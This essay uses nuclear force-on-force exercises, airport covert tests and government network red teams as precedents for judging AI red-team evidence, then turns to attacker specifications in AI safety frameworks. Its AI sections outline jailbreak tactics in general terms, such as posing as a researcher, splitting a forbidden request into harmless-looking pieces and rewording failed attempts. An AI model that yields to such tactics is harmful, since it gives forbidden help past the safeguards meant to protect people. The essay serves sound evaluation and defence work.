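# Force-on-force exercises and covert security tests as precedents for judging AI red-team evidence

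## Mock attacks as tests of security, and what they are meant to show

In a mock attack, people with official permission play the enemy and try to defeat a security system. Governments have used mock attacks for decades to judge the defences of nuclear plants, airports and computer networks, and AI companies now use them to judge measures against misuse of their systems. If the mock attackers fail, one might infer that real attackers would probably fail too.

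Regulators come close to making this inference themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent US agency that licenses commercial nuclear plants and oversees their security. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* calls staged assaults "the most realistic evaluation" of a plant's guards short of a real attack. The NRC is more cautious on the same page about whether any exercise can fully prepare a plant for terrorists. It says that a good security programme, with exercises, should prepare the plant for an attack equivalent to the one the regulator has specified, but its answer does not cover other attacks.

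According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025, guards defended their sites effectively in 30 of that year's 33 exercises. Whether this means that nine in ten real assaults would fail depends on what happens in an exercise.

### A staged assault on a nuclear plant

A force-on-force exercise is a staged armed attack on a guarded site, with simulated weapons, to test whether the guards can stop it. In 2005, Congress required these exercises at least once every three years at each nuclear power plant (Congressional Research Service, 2012). The company that holds the plant's licence (the licensee) must provide the guards.

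The NRC (2013) describes a mock attack in which attackers in camouflage creep towards the perimeter at night, carrying weapons that fire blanks and laser beams. Their objective is a target set, the minimum group of equipment that attackers must disable to cause a release of radioactivity. Only the attackers and the inspectors know which target set it is.

A force-on-force exercise takes weeks to prepare. As NRC staff explained in early 2026, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they study its defence plan, play out attacks on a tabletop and write the scenarios. The mock adversary force, which plays the attackers, then turns each scenario into a detailed mission and rehearses it. No scenario may exceed the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. During the exercise week, the plant needs two sets of guards, one to fight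 the mock attackers and one to keep guarding the plant.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, watched three of these inspections for its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO considered the laser equipment, then fairly new, a real improvement because participants previously had to judge for themselves whether a shot had hit. The plant chooses and trains controllers, who observe each attacker and each guard. The exercise ends when the guards stop the attack.

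The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons facilities, uses the same method at its own sites.

### An undercover test at an airport

In a covert test, the staff being tested do not know the test is taking place. The best-known examples come from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has been responsible for screening airline passengers and their bags in the United States since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

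TSA's page *Covert Testing* describes the procedure. On the morning of a test, inspectors warn the local police, for safety. Local TSA managers learn of the test only after it has begun, and the screeners get no notice. An inspector then tries to get through the checkpoint with a weapon, a mock bomb or a component of one, sometimes an item as small as a pen cap. Afterwards, the inspectors go over the result with the screeners, whether or not they found the item.

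GAO and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, both work independently of TSA and run their own tests. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that it had conducted four covert tests of TSA operations since 2014, with results too sensitive to discuss in public. GAO also reviews TSA's own testing programme, and its staff observed 26 covert tests for *Aviation Security*.

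### A red team in a government network

A red team is a group asked to think and act as an adversary to find weaknesses. The colour comes from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams on classified computer systems.

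In a recent example, the red team of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US government networks, attacked a large federal agency in early 2023 without telling the network's defenders. The team got into one part of the network through a web server with a known, unrepaired flaw and took full control of that part. It lacked the passwords to move from there into the main Windows network, so it sent deceptive emails to employees and got in that way. It then found unprotected administrator passwords and gained control of the whole Windows domain. The defenders noticed none of this, and the team then spent about three months working with them on what had gone wrong.

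### Attacks on AI systems

The AI systems that people attack in this way are mostly large language models, programs that produce text in reply to what a user types. Many can now also take actions, such as running code or using websites. A model may have learned dangerous information from its training data, so developers add safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

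AI red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make an AI system give forbidden help or take forbidden actions. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described a typical exercise after a workshop with testers from companies, government and universities. Testers are told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go. A tester might ask for the forbidden thing outright, then pose as a researcher who needs it, then break the request into pieces that look harmless.

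The workshop's participants acknowledged that the field has no agreed best practices. People also use the term "red-teaming" for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. This is different from testing whether its safeguards hold. If a model fails to explain how to make a poison, its safeguards may have blocked the answer, or it may lack the information. CSET suggests running the same exercise on a version of the model without safeguards to see how much the safeguards contribute.

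Majumdar and his co-authors argue more broadly that most exercises look for flaws in the model alone and neglect the product, the users and the organisation around it. If they are right, much AI red-teaming resembles testing only a plant's fence and then reporting on the security of the whole plant.

### Validity, and what to ask of a mock attack

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A result can be accurate and still give a conclusion little support. If guards stopped a squad on foot, that is decent evidence about how they would handle similar squads, but almost no evidence about how they would handle an attack from the air.

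A mock attack can be easier in some ways and harder in others than a real one. In 2018 GAO reviewed tests in which military red teams had broken into the computers of new weapon systems. Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that the extra access made up for the testers' deadlines and small budgets, which would not limit a real enemy. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how many months of work the extra access replaces.

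Six questions bring most of these disputes into the open, and they apply to an AI model as well as to a power plant.

- Which attacker did the test represent? Most of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed portrayed attackers of low to moderate skill.
- Who played the part, and how good were they at it?
- Were the defenders in their normal state? A plant knows the date of its exercise, and a screener does not. For an AI system the matter is the tested configuration: which version of the model, with which safeguards switched on.
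- What was forbidden? One military team was not allowed to touch a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system depended on it.
- How did someone turn the events into a result? An exercise that stops when the guards win at the fence produces a success, and no information about the guards inside.
- Who controlled the test, from the choice of scenario to the final verdict?

Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* skipped these questions when it compared a single failure in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 with reports that TSA screeners had failed 95% of checkpoint tests. The two figures cannot show which workforce was better at its job, because the tests were run and scored differently. The plant guards knew about the exercises in advance, while the screeners had no warning. Attackers also had to disable a whole target set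 to beat a plant, but a checkpoint failed if screeners missed one object.

### What success and failure each prove

A successful mock attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one shows only that these attackers failed under these conditions.

CISA's operation contains both cases. Once the team controlled the Windows domain, nobody could claim the domain was safe from a team of that kind. Earlier, though, the team held part of the agency's systems but was stuck there without passwords. If the test had ended then, the record would have shown, accurately, that the main network withstood skilled attackers who already had a foothold, even though an email to the right employee would still have let them in.

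Which of the two records a test produces often depends on how much time the testers have. Defence officials told GAO that most of their assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. They said a determined adversary could spend months or years. Test teams also look for the easiest way in, so even a successful attack leaves an unknown number of other weaknesses undiscovered.

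Successful mock attacks also need careful interpretation, because they prove a weakness only in what the testers attacked. In another version of TSA's *Covert Testing*, the agency pointed out that its testers do not have to face 18 other layers of airport security. A missed bomb part therefore shows a hole in the checkpoint, but not whether a bomber would have reached the aircraft.

Failed attacks are evidence of security, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the team was to succeed if there was a weakness to find. For example, suppose that a system is as likely as not to have a serious weakness, and that a red team would find such a weakness nine times in ten. If the team fails, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to about 9%. If the team would find it only two times in ten, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 44%. Both teams would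 report "no successful attacks", so the reader has to work out which kind of team it was, and the six questions above are mostly ways of doing so.

The asymmetry holds for AI too. CSET holds that red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and advises treating a result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A failed attack may be weaker evidence of security for AI than for a nuclear plant, because a squad that loses at the fence cannot try again a minute later, whereas someone whose jailbreak fails can reword it and try again with almost no effort until the monitoring catches the account.

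### Finding weaknesses and certifying defences

Mock attacks serve two purposes, which call for different tests. When the aim is to find weaknesses and repair them, the attackers should have every advantage, including plans of the site, inside knowledge and plenty of time, even if a real enemy would lack them. Certifying that a system meets a standard requires an attack that matches the threat named in that standard. The rules also have to be the same for everyone, and the pass mark has to be set before the test begins.

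Most programmes try to find weaknesses and measure performance at the same time. GAO wrote in *Transportation Security* (2008) that TSA's covert tests were meant to identify vulnerabilities in airport security systems and to measure how well those systems perform. These aims interfere with each other. TSA says that once its officers consistently catch a type of test, the testers devise a harder one. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it spoils the measurement, because screeners could improve every year and still fail at the same rate.

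The NRC's exercises also serve both purposes. The agency says they are meant to identify significant deficiencies, and it also relies on them to verify that plants are adequately protected. GAO saw both at one plant. Some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in each of three scenarios. In two, they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" them first, and the NRC could not validate the plant's defence in those two scenarios. The licensee then spent $37 million on improvements over six months. When the inspectors returned, the NRC concluded that the plant had adequately defended itself against an attack of the specified kind.

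The original inspection was very good at finding weaknesses, even though its scoring was muddled. The return visit was closer to a narrow certification of security. In GAO's view, a plant's ability to defend itself is essentially limited to attacks that resemble the design basis threat.

The NRC has since moved towards the first purpose. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), an April memorandum, records the commissioners' decision that exercise outcomes should be "about learning and correcting any weaknesses". The decision is part of a plan that will later leave the exercises to the licensees. These exercises may uncover as much as the old ones did, but they will be harder to cite as proof that a plant passed.

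AI companies and their audiences easily confuse the two purposes. CSET gives the example of the promise "we will red-team this AI model for safety", which describes an attempt to measure how safe the model is, but people often hear it as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Suppose a company's testers find twelve jailbreaks and its engineers block all twelve. The model is probably safer, but the exercise has not measured how many jailbreaks the testers missed. A regulator needs an estimate of that number to judge whether the safeguards will hold.

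## The design basis threat: testing against a specified attacker

No guard force can stop every conceivable attacker, so a plant's security should be judged against a specified one. For US nuclear plants, the NRC does this in the design basis threat, which specifies how many attackers a plant must be ready for, how well trained they are, and what weapons and tactics they use. It also covers the size of a vehicle bomb, an assault by water, the weight each attacker can carry, and help from someone who works at the plant.

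Specifying the attacker lets an exercise test whether the guards can keep that attacker from disabling a target set. According to GAO, the commissioners who head the NRC agreed in 2003 that guards must protect the vital equipment but need not "defeat" an attack, because that might take offensive tactics that private guards may not legally use.

The NRC describes the attackers to the public only in general terms, as several dedicated, well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider. It withholds the number of attackers and the list of weapons because terrorists could use them to plan an attack, for example by sending more people than the plants prepare for. As a result, someone who reads that guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises cannot find out how strong the attackers were.

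Two exclusions from the design basis threat are public. Since 1967, nuclear plants have not had to protect themselves against an "enemy of the United States", a rule NRC officials traced to the fear that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. Their guards also do not have to fight off aircraft.

### Four versions in thirty years

The 1977 version of the design basis threat required plants to protect against a violent assault from outside and against an insider in any position. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), this meant plants had to build barriers around vital equipment, improve their alarms and keep a minimum number of guards on duty with semiautomatic weapons.

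In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, and someone drove a vehicle onto the site of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The NRC then added a vehicle bomb to the design basis threat, and plants had to install vehicle barriers. The NRC next revised the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, adding more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger bomb.

Congress ordered a further revision in 2005 and gave the NRC twelve factors to consider. The resulting rule took effect in April 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the hypothetical attackers could now work in several teams, enter at several points and combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. The rule also assumed they were willing to die, as the secret 2003 version already had.

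Both later revisions followed an attack by aircraft, but neither includes such an attack. The NRC argued that the military and other federal bodies protect the airspace, and that plants already had to limit the damage from a crash. In 2009 it also required new reactor designs to withstand the impact of a large airliner. Force-on-force exercises do not test any of these measures.

The list of weapons has been just as contentious. According to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff proposed giving the attackers more capabilities in January 2009, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant. Critics complained that the threat still left out rocket-propelled grenades, which terrorists use, and that the NRC had not based it on the worst attack that intelligence agencies considered credible.

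### The danger or the defender's budget

The NRC described its 2003 version as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should be expected to defend against "under existing law". This definition depends on what can be expected of the guards, so it is not simply an estimate of the danger from terrorists.

Because the formula refers to existing law, a change in the law could change the threat it specifies even if the terrorists stayed the same. In 2003, federal law generally barred plant guards from using automatic weapons, while NRC officials told GAO that attackers could get any weapon sold on the black market. If Congress had let the guards carry automatic weapons, the largest threat they could reasonably face would have grown. The formula therefore sets the limit of a company's duty, and the actual danger may be well beyond that limit.

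There is a decent case for setting the threat this way. A power company cannot maintain an army, and a standard that no plant could meet would not distinguish good plants from bad ones. The commissioners also said that defence against some threats was mainly the federal government's job, and told their staff to keep working with other agencies on attacks that exceed the specified one. But a plant can still meet every requirement and be vulnerable to a plausible attack if nobody else has prepared for it.

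In its 2006 report, GAO compared NRC threat analysts' drafts of the 2003 design basis threat with the final version to try to find out how much of it was based on intelligence and how much on cost.

The analysts based the number of attackers mostly on intelligence about the size of terrorist cells worldwide, choosing a number within the usual range. They assumed that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily attack the same plant. The commissioners accepted the number. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted it, though they stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

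In January 2003 the analysts sent interested parties a draft that included a large vehicle bomb. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected that so large a bomb was improbable, that the police would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land to put barriers far enough away. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size NEI had proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including one would not be practical. One commissioner preferred to keep the larger bomb and exempt plants that had too little land. This would have kept the estimate of the danger separate from the question of which plants could defend against it.

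NEI wrote that one weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The analysts dropped several of the weapons NEI had objected to. They kept one that they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it.

The commissioners removed two weapons that the analysts had recommended including. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them.

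The industry had less success in opposing the inclusion of a violent insider in the design basis threat. NEI estimated that defending against one would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra staff, and said it had found no cost-effective defence. The analysts kept the insider in the threat anyway. The commissioners then added that a plant could make such an insider less likely with a programme of background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

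GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined", but thought the way the NRC had gathered comments made it look as if industry had influenced the threat assessment, because the same analysts had heard objections about cost while they were studying the intelligence. GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably handle. It recommended that they write some, and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

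NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and from what was reasonable to require, rather than from the industry's objections. They said they had deliberately combined the two steps to save time after September 11 and planned to separate them in future. They also said written criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

The reply may be true. Outsiders cannot check it because the intelligence is secret, but they can compare the NRC's design basis threat with the one DOE uses for sites where sabotage could release radioactivity. DOE used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, yet its list included weapons that the NRC's did not, some of which NRC staff had considered and then removed. NRC officials rejected comparisons with DOE's nuclear weapons sites because thieves there would have to get out as well as in, but this objection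 does not apply to sites where the concern is sabotage. It seems that the NRC based the number of attackers on the danger, but based the list of weapons partly on what it thought plants could afford.

### Exercises that stopped short of the threat

An exercise can also be easier than the design basis threat. From 1991 to 2001 the NRC ran force-on-force exercises at every commercial plant, about once every eight years. GAO reviewed the reports on 80 of these exercises and found that the NRC had never tested several aspects of the threat that plants were supposed to withstand.

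The official in charge of the programme said the full set of capabilities was not used because it would have made the exercises too rigorous. He said the attackers would have reached their objectives too often, and the NRC might have ended up abolishing the programme. The NRC planned to include all the capabilities in a second round that began in 2000, but none of those exercises did so before the programme stopped in September 2001.

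This account is unusually frank about how a test's results can shape its difficulty. The official may have been right that an easier programme was better than none, because the exercises still found weaknesses that plants could repair. But nobody could use the results to show that a plant met the standard. If the organisers leave out capabilities because the attackers would win with them, the guards' success rate partly reflects how hard the test could be before the programme lost political support.

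DOE, by contrast, tested every adversary capability in its design basis threat and often tested beyond it, because its officials wanted to know how secure a facility was and what needed improvement. GAO recommended that the NRC test the full threat too. The NRC objected that GAO's report was historical and ignored changes since 2001, but it did not comment on the recommendation.

In its revived exercises, the NRC limited mock attackers to the design basis threat, but by 2006 the commissioners had approved one exception. A plant that clearly won its first two mock attacks could volunteer for a harder third one to find out how much margin it had. Plants that didn't qualify or didn't volunteer faced only the standard attack.

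### The scenario cap of 2026

In February 2026, NRC staff set out plans for mock attackers to use less than the full design basis threat. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes a scoring method that would limit how many attributes of the threat a single scenario may use. NEI was due to propose the method that same month, and the staff would evaluate it before adopting it. The commissioners approved a wider reform of the inspections in April, but the cap required only that the staff notify them, not that they vote on it.

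The staff argue that combining too many capabilities in one scenario makes the exercise less realistic, because the scenario becomes complicated and the organisers have to simulate more of it. They say a cap would focus the exercise on the attributes that intelligence suggests are most probable, and would make scenarios more consistent between plants. The proposal also has a respectable precedent, since DOE's exercises now use a scoring matrix of this kind. The old contrast between DOE, which tested everything, and the NRC, which held back, may therefore be less sharp than it was.

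But the staff also say that the cap would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". This is nearly the 2003 formula, which the NRC has already used once to remove weapons from the design basis threat and would now use again to choose from what remains.

The cap matters most for testing combinations of attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat has twelve attributes and a scenario may use six. Two exercises could cover all twelve, but at most 30 of the 66 possible pairs would appear together. Attacks are often hard to stop because they combine attributes, as the NRC recognised in 2007 when it added a vehicle bomb that coincides with another assault to the design basis threat.

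The staff also plan to stop performance-testing certain tactics, such as the use of an "unattended opening", a narrow pathway that crosses a security boundary. They say this tactic is hard to simulate, makes the exercise unfair and has led to exercises without a clear result. Inspectors would look for vulnerable pathways during other inspections instead. This is sensible if the simulation is poor, but an inspector's opinion that nobody could use an opening is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to use it.

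The staff acknowledge that both changes could lead people to think the exercises do not test the whole threat. They would be right about any exercise under a binding cap. Federal law requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the staff maintain that the exercises will still do so.

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has been the most vocal critic of the April reform. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. He is criticizing the transfer of the exercises to the plants, due by 2028 according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). His worry about conflicts of interest also applies to the cap, because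 the plants' trade association is drafting this limit on the attacks they will face. The staff could reject a lenient draft, and outsiders could judge the result more easily if the NRC published how many attributes the cap allows and how many it leaves out.

### The proposed security rule of June 2026

On June 23, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a larger change, which would replace many of its detailed security requirements with performance-based ones. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burden without compromising security. In the formal notice, the NRC (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry.

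In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman argues that the only purpose of the proposed changes is to save money. He objects that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who might arrive late and lack the training. The organisation also says that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radioactivity than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It welcomes one provision, however, which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain nuclear fuels.

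A design basis threat works as a standard only together with a definition of what the attacker must not achieve. If the organisation has described the proposal correctly, the rule would change that definition but keep the same specified attacker. A plant could then pass even if the squad did damage that would have counted as a failure under the old definition.

Comments on the security rule closed on July 27, and the rule does not appear to have become final by early October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported then on a different rule, about test data, which the NRC called its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's 2025 order. The security rule responds to the same order, so it presumably could have counted as the first major change if it had already been final.

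### Attackers in AI safety frameworks

Developers of advanced AI models publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities would lead them to add which safeguards. They also specify attackers, though more loosely than the NRC does. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. A model can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The attackers in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ranged from people with a basic technical background to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

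These tiers leave out how good the attackers are at getting past the defences, which a nuclear design basis threat describes. OpenAI's novice is a novice at biology or chemistry, but might be very good at jailbreaks or might copy one posted online. So a test in which amateurs fail to get dangerous answers does not show whether the safeguards would stop a novice using an expert's jailbreak. To specify the attacker properly, a developer would have to state the attacker's skill at both the science and jailbreaking, how much time they have, and how many accounts.

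The developers choose these tiers themselves, and no public authority appears to have set a common attacker for them. The nuclear equivalent would be for each licensee to write its own design basis threat and for the NRC to check only that it had written one. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) asks developers to specify the threat actors that their security measures should stop. It mentions outsiders and insiders but leaves the details to the developer. California's September 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and likewise lets them define their own thresholds.

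Anthropic's policy shows how much can depend on the choice of attacker. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without the company's safeguards. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, among others, but not state-backed teams that single out Anthropic with new methods of attack. In mid-May 2025 the company also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. About a week later, it announced that it had activated the ASL-3 protections with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.

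Two red teams could have tested the company that month, one playing a criminal gang and failing to steal the weights, the other playing an engineer with lasting access and succeeding. The second result would have counted against the company's claim to meet the standard under the earlier wording, but it falls outside the standard as later worded. The company would therefore pass, even though its computers and staff had not changed and the second team had stolen the weights.

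Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get that kind of access. In 2003 the nuclear industry had similarly argued against having to defend against a violent insider, saying it could find no affordable defence, but it had to persuade a regulator and only partly succeeded, whereas Anthropic could decide alone. Anthropic did at least publish its new wording, while the public still does not know which two weapons the NRC's commissioners removed from their list.

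## Who plays the attacker: training, resources and conflicts of interest

A design basis threat describes an attacker, and someone has to play that attacker. How dangerous the mock attackers are depends on their skill, their resources (time, tools and information) and how much they want to win. If any of these is lacking, the defence looks better than it is, because the failed attack still counts as a successful defence. An unskilled squad sets off the alarms, a squad without a plan of the site heads for the wrong building, and a squad that would like the guards to win may not push very hard.

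An attacking team's strength in one property does little to make up for weakness in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers beat a badly defended site only if they are skilled enough, equipped enough and trying hard enough, and that each condition is met nine times in ten. They will then expose the site's weakness about 73% of the time. If they try hard enough only three times in ten, the figure falls to 24%, and even perfect skill would raise it only to 27%. A failed attack by this less motivated team is therefore much weaker evidence that the site is secure.

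### Guards in the role of terrorists

When the NRC began force-on-force exercises in 1982, the nuclear industry supplied most of the attackers. The NRC (2004) acknowledged that some teams came from the guard force being tested. Others came from other plants with the same owner, from unrelated guard forces or from the police.

GAO found in 2003 that the guards on these teams had trained only to defend a plant, not in offensive tactics or with the weapons that terrorists might use. Plant managers also took part, with little or no training even in defence. GAO added that some of the attackers might have an interest in losing, since a win for the defenders would suggest that the plant's security was adequate.

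GAO gave no example of an exercise that the attackers had lost on purpose, so the evidence of poor skill is stronger than the evidence of poor motivation. The NRC's 2003 pilot exercises also support this conclusion. In a September letter, the NRC (2004) wrote that the attackers "appeared to perform to the best of their ability", but that some of them had not carried out the offensive tactics one would expect of a credible adversary.

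Lyman (2014), in *The NRC's Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack*, recalled that US Army Special Forces soldiers had helped to plan and carry out the mock attacks of the 1990s. He thought they had been too good at it for the industry's liking. His account fits with GAO's if the soldiers mostly drew up plans that guards then carried out.

At its own sites, DOE instead used a composite adversary force of guards drawn from all its facilities and trained in offensive tactics. DOE officials told GAO that team members had an "adversary" mind-set, meaning they could think and act like terrorists. DOE had a school for this training, which NRC staff attended while redesigning their own programme. Although the team members were still guards, most of them would not be fighting their own colleagues.

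### The NRC chooses a new force

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the agency chose who would play the attacker in future exercises. The staff considered keeping the old system, letting each plant train its own team to NRC standards, or having the industry train a common pool. They also considered hiring their own force or borrowing one from another federal agency. Hiring their own would have required 40 new full-time employees, whom they did not expect to recruit by the October 2004 deadline.

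The industry wanted to keep control of the attackers by having each plant train its own. Its representatives warned that a single force would become so good at attacking plants that it would exceed the design basis threat. The concern was reasonable, because with 65 sites to test every three years, the force would attack about 20 plants a year, and no terrorist group gets that much practice. But letting each plant train its own attackers would have kept the old conflict of interest and let the attackers' skill vary from plant to plant.

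In December 2003 the commissioners chose the common pool. The NRC would write standards for the attackers' fitness, training and tactics, and the industry would select and train them. The staff hoped that pool members would return to their own plants after two or three years and teach the guards there what they had learned. If the pool proved unsatisfactory, the staff were to be ready to set up a force under the NRC's own control.

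DOE had offered in June 2003 to supply trained attackers, but the staff left the offer out of the options paper. The chairman and two commissioners later said they did not recall hearing about it, although an NRC section chief said he had told the commissioners in a briefing that DOE could do the job. The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered the offer viable and concluded that the paper should have included it.

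### The Wackenhut contract

NEI invited bids to run the new force and received two. In June 2004 it gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. The section chief who had drafted the options had never imagined that a security firm would get the job.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the contract a "blatant conflict of interest". In Time's *Are These Towers Safe?*, Representative Edward Markey compared it to "a take-home exam".

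Wackenhut had good reasons to go easy on its own guards. A defeat would embarrass it in front of a customer, and NEI, which had hired the attackers, represented the companies whose plants they attacked. At plants guarded by its competitors, Wackenhut had the opposite incentive, because a defeat might bring it new business. An NRC division director wondered at the time whether the company would attack those plants more aggressively. This conflict of interest could make some plants look stronger than they were and others weaker.

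Critics could also point to a recent case at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee guarded by a Wackenhut subsidiary. In June 2003, DOE staged four mock attacks there. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before, and it called the results tainted. The two guards denied that this had affected what they did.

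Several current and former guards told the inspectors that such leaks had happened under several contractors since the mid-1980s. The inspectors considered these accounts credible but found no documents to confirm them. Two Wackenhut employees the guards had named denied passing on information.

None of this shows that mock attackers held back. The problem at Y-12 was that Wackenhut staff helped plan the tests as well as defend against them, so information could easily pass from planners to defenders. The NRC's arrangement carried a similar risk because, although NRC inspectors chose the targets, the Wackenhut-run force wrote the detailed attack plans.

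### Measures against the conflict

In September 2004, NEI made three commitments to the NRC. The manager of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, bypassing the head of the division that guarded nuclear plants. The attack force would recruit from all plants, including those guarded by Wackenhut's competitors, and no member would attack the plant where they normally worked.

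The last two commitments were easy to check from the team's roster, and about a third of the attackers did come from other firms. The first was harder to check, and NEI's director of security acknowledged that he had to take the chief executive's word for who reported to whom. Even if the company kept that commitment, both chains of command still led to the chief executive, who was responsible for both the attackers and the guards. All three commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them.

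The NRC relied more on watching the exercises. It argued that its own staff designed, ran and judged them, and would notice attackers who were not trying. Richard Michau, the president of Wackenhut's nuclear division, told Time that it would be "pretty obvious" if the attackers took it easy. Observers could plausibly notice a squad that dawdles in the open, but they are less likely to notice a team that chooses a slightly worse route or a guard who has heard which building to watch.

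Military expertise helps with the subtler cases. According to the NRC, its inspection teams include active-duty members of US special operations forces, who help write the scenarios, advise the mock attackers and independently evaluate their performance. They partly judge the results of their own advice, but they know what a serious assault looks like and work for neither Wackenhut nor the industry.

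The NRC also saw an advantage in choosing Wackenhut, writing in October 2004 that the company's familiarity with nuclear plants should make its people more knowledgeable adversaries. That is probably true, but the choice was awkward for the same reason, since the people who know most about attacking a guarded plant tend to earn their living by guarding one.

### What the inspector general found

In 2006 the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation. Its staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no irregularities, and the NRC inspectors' measures for detecting them appeared sufficient to the staff. By then the Wackenhut manager whose job was to keep the two sides apart had moved to an operations post elsewhere in the company.

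The NRC Office of the Inspector General reviewed the programme again three years later. Its *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) addresses the conflict of interest only in a footnote, which explains that the NRC does not oversee the attacking teams but that inspectors monitor their performance with help from military personnel. The auditors considered the programme's controls adequate.

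They heard almost the opposite of what the critics had feared. Most of the NRC regional staff they interviewed called the inspections too adversarial and blamed an overly aggressive mentality among the headquarters team and the mock attackers. A few thought the scenarios exaggerated the real threat. Headquarters staff who gave an opinion said the exercises were a fair test.

This is decent evidence that the attackers generally wanted to win, but it doesn't rule out that they eased off at plants Wackenhut guarded. The natural check would be to compare results at those plants with results elsewhere, allowing somewhat for how strong each site was. The auditors watched two inspections and analysed budgets and working hours, but they did not make that comparison.

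The overall results don't show whether the attackers got better, either. Lyman put the failure rate at roughly half of all exercises in the years before September 2001, and at about 5% after the NRC revamped the programme. But plants had also become much harder targets, since the industry spent over $1.2 billion on security after the attacks, according to an NEI figure in GAO's 2006 report. NRC officials told GAO that the new attackers had training in military tactics, while Lyman says that the agency had reduced the role of the special forces soldiers. The fall in the failure rate could therefore understate or overstate how much the plants improved, depending on whether the new attackers were better or worse than the old ones.

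### Who attacks AI systems

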